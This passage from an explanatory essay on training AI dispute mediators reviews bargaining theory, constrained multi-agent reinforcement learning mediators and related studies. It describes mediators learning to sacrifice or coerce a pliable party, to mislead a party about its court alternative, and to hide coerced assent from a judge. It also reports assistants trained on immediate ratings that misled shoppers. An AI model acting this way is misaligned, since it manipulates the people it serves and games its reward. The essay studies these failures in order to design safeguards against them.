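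This could be reasonable persuasion, or minority members may have given way because they saw they were outnumbered. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, reports that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Even so, the experiment is an imperfect guide to disputes, because endorsing a statement didn't require anyone to pay or give up anything. A dispute between two parties also has no majority. If A and B rank two proposals in opposite orders, the vote is a tie and some other rule has to settle it.

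*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives another reason to prefer rankings to welfare functions, which let people gain influence by overstating how strongly they feel. It adds that a fair count of votes is not enough if the model predicts some people's votes badly. Language models may misread people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. The essay suggests showing participants the predictions so they can correct them. It also warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements, which would resemble the vague settlements that satisfied the judge in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

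### Estimating what private parties want

Mediator.ai applies some of these ideas to private disputes. Ian Clarke, founder of the peer-to-peer network Freenet, launched it on 20 April 2026, according to EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI*. In *Show HN*, posted on the forum Hacker News under the username sanity, Clarke traces the idea to hiring a mediator for a prenuptial agreement. Nash's solution seemed to offer a systematic method, but it requires a utility function for each party, a rule that assigns a number to every possible set of terms. Even experts find such functions hard to write for complicated agreements.

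Clarke gets around this by having a language model interview each party and then compare draft agreements. Clarke says language models are poor at assigning utilities directly but good at making comparisons, which software can use to estimate the utilities. A genetic algorithm then searches for a better agreement by repeatedly altering and recombining the highest-scoring drafts.

The launch post names Nash's solution but describes the goal as an agreement "all parties are likely to agree to". The two can differ because the terms most likely to be accepted may give less to a party whose answer depends less on the exact amount. A system that maximised the Nash product would not give that party less for that reason, provided its estimates of the parties' utilities were right.

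Several people who replied to sanity questioned the website's example of a bakery with two owners. Daniel wanted to keep their original 50/50 split, and Maya wanted 70% for herself. The proposed agreement gave Maya 60%, with a way for Daniel to return to 50%. Critics saw this as splitting the difference, which favours whoever makes the more extreme demand. One commenter feared that parties would pretend to care more than they do, and another replied that Nash's solution ignores the scale of people's stated preferences. The reply is correct about a party who exaggerates everything equally, but it does not cover one who exaggerates one issue more than the others or overstates its alternative to a deal.

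*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes a mediator that does not use utilities. The mediator asks each party only for the direction in which it would most like to change the current terms, so claims about how strongly a party feels have no effect. The paper proves that, under certain mathematical conditions, this method reaches terms from which no small change would help everyone. In a dispute over several issues, the method could find valuable trades. In the 100-unit dispute, A always wants more and B always wants A to have less, so every possible split meets that standard and the guarantee gives no reason to choose 60/40 over 70/30.

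All of these methods count only the people who are negotiating. *Bargaining Over Bias* simulates 20 stakeholders who negotiate how fair an AI system must be. A procedure that combines medians with Nash's solution raised their total satisfaction by about 60%, but the study treats this as separate from the system's effects on the public. Similarly, a mediated custody agreement could have a high Nash product for the parents and still force their children to change schools.

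## Constraints that protect a party's freedom to refuse

A developer can also leave a mediator's goal unchanged but limit how the mediator may reach it, for example with a rule that nobody should end up worse off for having taken part. Researchers have trained mediators under such rules, but in small games rather than conversations.

### A mediator that agents can decline

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) studies a mediator that makes moves for other agents with their permission. Each agent can play for itself or commit to letting the mediator choose its move, and the agents that commit form a coalition. The mediator and the agents all learn by reinforcement learning, and each agent learns only from its own reward.

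The simplest version, the naive mediator, maximises the coalition's total welfare:

Σ Vⱼ(C), summed over every agent j in the coalition C

Here Vⱼ(C) is the future reward that agent j can expect when the coalition is C. This goal is enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where two agents do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. Without a mediator, the trained agents cooperated in less than 1% of games. With the naive mediator, both agents committed about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate when both had committed and to defect when only one had, so neither could exploit the other.

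The naive mediator fails when the largest total comes at one agent's expense. In another game, agents X and Y get 1 point each if both defect and 2 each if both cooperate. Y can also sacrifice its points, which gives X 5 and Y nothing. Because this total of 5 is higher than the 4 from cooperating, the naive mediator learned to sacrifice Y. Y then learned to refuse, committing in only 0.2% of games, and both agents went back to defecting.

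Ivanov and colleagues therefore add two constraints, where E means the average over the coalitions that may form:

- Incentive compatibility: an agent in the coalition should expect at least as much as it would get outside, so E[Vᵢ(C)] ≥ E[Vᵢ(C without i)].
- Encouragement: an agent outside should not expect more than it would get by joining, so E[Vᵢ(C with i)] ≥ E[Vᵢ(C)].

They enforce the constraints with weights that change during training. When the mediator chooses a move for agent i, it learns from

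coalition's total reward + λᵢ × (agent i's reward) − Σ μⱼ × (reward of each outside agent j)

The software regularly updates the weight λᵢ:

log λᵢ ← log λᵢ − α × [Vᵢ(C) − Vᵢ(C without i)]

where α sets the size of the step. If agent i would do better outside, the bracket is negative and λᵢ rises, so agent i's reward counts for more. Once committing is worth more than refusing, λᵢ falls again. The weights μⱼ enforce the encouragement constraint in the same way. Because an agent cannot be inside and outside at once, part of the mediator learns to predict every agent's reward for any coalition, including ones that did not form.

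With the constraints, X and Y both committed in at least 98% of games. The mediator had them cooperate about 60% of the time and sacrificed Y the other 40%.

The encouragement constraint matters only with three or more agents. In the public goods game, each agent can keep one unit or contribute it to a pot, which the game multiplies and divides equally among everyone. With three agents and a pot that doubles, each gains one unit if all contribute. If only two contribute, they gain a third of a unit each and the third agent gains four thirds, so it does better by staying out. The constrained mediator learned to contribute only 77% of the time when two agents had committed, close to the 75% at which an agent gains as much by joining as by staying out. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

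| Public goods game | No mediator | Naive | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, one turn | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 agents, one turn | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 agents, one turn | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 3 agents, ten turns, free to leave after each | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 3 agents, ten turns, committed for all ten | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The last two rows differ only in how long a commitment lasts. A longer commitment lets an agent accept an early loss for a later gain, but it takes away the agent's right to leave before the gain arrives. People in mediation can usually walk out at any time, so the weaker results of the one-turn commitment better indicate what a mediator could achieve with them.

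### What the constraint leaves unprotected

Incentive compatibility guarantees little, as Y's results show. Each party could have had 1 point by refusing. With the mediator, Y averaged about 1.2 points and X about 3.2, so Y received only about 8% of their combined gain. In the 40% of games in which the mediator sacrificed Y, Y got less than it would have by refusing. The constraint allows this because it applies to averages.

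A developer who wants to protect each person has to check each settlement, because a constraint on the average can leave some people below their floors. In the dispute over 100 units, suppose B's floor is 35 and the agreement reward shrinks by a tenth each turn. If every settlement must give B at least 35, the mediator does best by pressing A for eight turns and B for three, for a split of 62–38 and a reward of 0.31. If B's share only has to average 35 over many such disputes, the mediator can press only B in three out of four and only A in the fourth. B then ends 5 units below its floor in three disputes and 15 above it in the other, and the average reward rises to 0.47.

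In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), every agent submits the move it would make by itself and chooses whether to delegate. The mediator calculates what each agent would have received from those moves, then looks for moves that give the delegating agents the highest total without giving any of them less than that amount.

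Another advantage of this comparison is that the mediator cannot alter it. In Ivanov and colleagues' games, an agent's reward for refusing depends partly on how the mediator plays for everyone else, so a mediator could make its offer look better by making refusal worse. McAleer and colleagues compare their design with a "punishing" mediator that does this deliberately. For example, if one diner declines to let a punishing booking service choose a restaurant, the service sends everyone else to that diner's restaurant to overcrowd it. In random games with many possible moves, few learning agents delegated to the punishing mediator.

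McAleer and colleagues also tested what happens when the mediator misjudges what people want. Their booking service predicted diners' tastes from Yelp reviews but could not see their private preferences. When the predictions were poor, the simulated diners stopped delegating, and total welfare fell to roughly its level without a mediator. The right to refuse limited the damage from the mediator's errors, but only because the diners knew their own tastes.

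Language models can also use such a right, though some do so better than others. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models propose mediators for four games, vote on the proposals and then decide whether to delegate. The models knew in advance what the chosen mediator would do in every case. They achieved about 70% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% without a mediator. But GPT-4o achieved only 24%, and sometimes acted at random to stay unpredictable even after working out that delegating was its best choice.

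### A mediator that only chooses who leads

The mediator in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) has much less power. It chooses which agent leads each round, and the other agents respond to the leader's move. It tries to raise the lowest total score among the agents. It also keeps a record of past rewards, so an agent that leads fairly can expect to lead again. Because that incentive disappears in the last round, the mediator can threaten to transfer points between agents at the end.

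In one version of the game of chicken, a leader that drives straight gets 7 points and leaves a follower 2, while a leader that brakes gives everyone 6. Over four rounds with two agents, if the same selfish agent always led, the other would get 8 points. If two selfish agents took turns leading, each would get 18, and if the leader braked every time, each would get 24. The mediator reached this last, fair result. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma it came close to the best result, and in both games it did better than a fixed leader, strict alternation or a vote.

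This mediator protects the lowest score but not the freedom to refuse, because followers respond automatically and nobody can leave. The experiment shows that power over turns alone can make outcomes fairer. A mediator in a dispute has similar power when it decides whose proposal to discuss first. But a leader in these games controls the outcome of the round, whereas someone who proposes first in mediation does not.

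### Why refusal is harder in a conversation

A developer could use Ivanov and colleagues' adjustable weights to train a mediator for disputes. The training software has access to each simulated party's floor, so it could increase the weight on a party's surplus whenever that party's settlements fell too low. The developer would not have to guess the size of a fixed penalty, but would still need the check on each settlement.

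The way the agents protected themselves is harder to reproduce for people. Y played many times and learned from its own reward that the naive mediator was harmful. A person may go through only one divorce or one dispute with a landlord, and may never learn what would have happened if they had refused. Refusing is also an explicit move in the games, whereas a person may say "fine" just to end a conversation.

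The largest difference is that a mediator can change how much a person thinks they would get by refusing. Suppose B could get 35 units in court, and the mediator convinces B that the court would award only 20. A settlement of 30 now looks like a gain of 10 to B, although it is a loss of 5. A rule that relies on B's stated floor would allow the settlement. A developer training with simulated parties can avoid this by fixing the floor before the talks begin, but real parties don't come with a floor already recorded.

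People's priorities can also change. Hale and Gratch asked the sellers in their jersey dispute to divide 100 points among the issues before and after the talks. The two allocations had an average correlation of only 0.58. This does not show that mediators caused the change, since some sellers had no mediator and people may divide points inconsistently. Some changes are also good, since someone who learns that their claim is weak should lower their expectations.

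### Paying for a justified impasse and removing the hurry

Rewarding a mediator only for deals encourages it to push for one even when every possible deal would harm someone. The developer could extend the floor penalty so that ending the talks when the zone of possible agreement is empty earns a reward of 1, the same as an acceptable deal. Liu and colleagues trained a language model buyer that learned to leave impossible negotiations when a bad deal scored lower than leaving, though it acted for one side and received no extra reward for a correct refusal.

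The mediator may give up too soon, and rewarding speed makes this more likely. Suppose the mediator thinks there is a 50% chance that a zone exists, and needs ten turns either to reach a deal or to establish that none is possible. If delay doesn't reduce the reward, trying first earns 1 in both cases, while quitting at once earns 0.5 on average. If each turn reduces the remaining reward by a tenth, trying first earns only about 0.35, so quitting at once earns more.

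Removing the discount therefore prevents needless impasses and relieves some of the pressure on the pliable party. Support for this change comes from calculations and theory, including Fanning's argument against rewarding early agreements. But removing the discount also encourages long talks, which can hurt the same party. If B's floor is 25, the 60–40 settlement gives B 15 units more than its floor but takes 13 turns. If each turn costs B more than about 1.15 units in fees or lost wages, B would have been better off not negotiating. The developer could subtract these costs from each party's surplus, so that the penalty for delay matches what the delay costs the parties.

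Rewarding impasses is safest in simulation, where the software can check whether a zone of possible agreement exists. If a company kept training its mediator on real disputes, it would have to rely on what the parties said about their limits. A party that exaggerated the minimum it would accept could then make giving up look like the right decision.

### Simulated parties who can leave

The mediator also needs practice with parties who refuse. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues give the simulated opponent a chance of walking away from a certain round onward. The chance is zero if the current offer meets the opponent's limit. Otherwise it rises with the size of the shortfall and as time runs out. If simulated disputants followed this rule, a mediator that kept proposing terms below a party's limit would risk a walkout.

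Practice parties that refuse only terms below their minimum would still teach a mediator that it can press them without risk as long as the terms stay above that minimum. People left negotiations with Facebook's agents out of frustration in 2017, but these practice parties never do. A mediator should therefore also practise with parties who leave when it presses them too hard, even if the terms are acceptable.

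Varying the simulated parties' conflict styles also helps keep the mediator from learning to press everyone in a particular role, such as tenants. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* defines conflict styles by how strongly a party pursues its own concerns and how far it tries to satisfy others'. A developer could assign these traits independently of the party's role, floor and strength of claim, so that being a tenant would no longer predict yielding.

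But variety also makes it easier for the mediator to learn to target individuals, so it helps only if training does not reward targeting. The swap test would show whether the mediator had learned to do this.

### Asking again, in private and later

Some systems already reject agreements that look forced. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), language models with opposing personas negotiate a joint answer to a user's question. The judge that decides whether they have agreed must say no if one side gave in unwillingly, for instance by saying "fine, whatever". It must also reject agreements that state vague principles without specific actions. The first rule would catch open reluctance, but a mediator trained against such a judge could learn to get parties to give in without showing it. The judge filters that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly successful for a similar reason.

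Ratings collected later are harder to game, because people have had time to see what they agreed to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on simulated customers' ratings. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated result of the purchase. 200 people then used the assistants to choose products whose features they could not see.

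| Assistant trained on | Rating at once (1 to 5) | Rating after learning the result | Average benefit | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Later ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Buying nothing counts as a benefit of 0, and buying an unsuitable product counts as −1. On average, people who used the first assistant were worse off than if they had bought nothing, yet they were just as satisfied at the time. A party's approval at the end of mediation could be equally misleading.

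A person who settles never sees what the court would have awarded, whereas a buyer can check whether a television has the promised resolution. A model could estimate the award, but it should use the evidence in the case and not the transcript of the talks, so that the mediator's statements cannot affect the estimate. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation removes an assistant's incentive to mislead if the assistant's claims cannot influence the simulation.

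Research on human mediators suggests that a private check should ask whether a party still accepts the settlement, without arguing for it. *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) reviewed 47 studies for the American Bar Association. Private meetings before mediation increased settlement and reduced later conflict when mediators used them to build trust. When mediators used them to win acceptance of proposals, the effects were neutral or harmful. Parties who spent more time in private meetings during mediation were more likely to return to court to enforce the agreement.

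Letting real parties withdraw after they agree can also cause problems. One side may already have paid or moved out, and a tough bargainer could accept, wait, and then refuse in order to demand more. A short period for reconsidering, before either side has to act, would limit these problems but would catch only regrets that appear quickly. In training, the developer can ask simulated parties at any later point whether they regret the agreement, since no one has to undo a real one.

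### Limiting uneven pressure without forbidding it

The developer could require the mediator to address both parties equally often. This would stop it from pressing only B, but in the invented dispute B would still make most of the concessions. Requiring equal concessions would produce a 60–40 split, but it would reward a party for opening with a larger demand. If B opens at 60 instead of 50, the gap grows from 20 units to 30, each side gives up 15, and B ends with 45 instead of 40.

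Equal treatment can also be unfair when one demand is much less realistic than the other. Suppose B demands 50 because it misread a contract that entitles it to 20. A mediator that avoids challenging B because B yields easily would deprive it of information it needs. The talks might fail, and B might then lose in court.

Many human mediators accept this argument. *Seminar Materials 2018* (2018), from a US court's mediation seminar, lists "exerting some pressure" as part of a mediator's persistence and distinguishes it from coercion or intimidation. Hale and Gratch similarly told their mediators that they might intervene when one side made demands the other could not meet. But parties may not want what mediators are comfortable doing. *Mediation Quality Task Force (Mediator Analytical Techniques)* (2008) describes a substantial gap between how willing users are to have mediators evaluate their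 disputes and how willing mediators are to do so.

The evidence on pressure from mediators is mixed. Wissler (2018), in *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force*, counted the effects reported in the 47 studies. Pressing or directive behaviour increased settlement in 11 findings, reduced it in 5 and made no difference in 14. It improved the parties' relationships or views of the mediation in 1 finding, worsened them in 6 and had no effect in 6. Asking the parties for their own solutions increased settlement in 4 findings and made no difference in 2, with no harm reported, though only 5 studies examined it. The review gave weak and strong studies equal weight. Mediators may also press hardest when talks are already failing, which would make pressure look less effective than it is.

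These results favour limiting the kind of pressure a mediator uses more than the amount. The court seminar's materials place a mediator's methods on a scale from open questions, to asking a party to answer the other side's arguments, to giving opinions and making pronouncements. A developer could let the mediator challenge any demand with a question or a request for evidence, but allow a warning about the likely result in court only if the case file supports it. The same standard would apply to A and B, even if B needed more challenges because its claim had more gaps.

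A mediator rewarded for agreement has an incentive to find the more pliable party's claim weak, so a separate model that is not told which party is yielding should judge whether a warning is supported. That model could still be wrong about the law or the facts, so the party must remain free to hear the challenge to their claim and still refuse.
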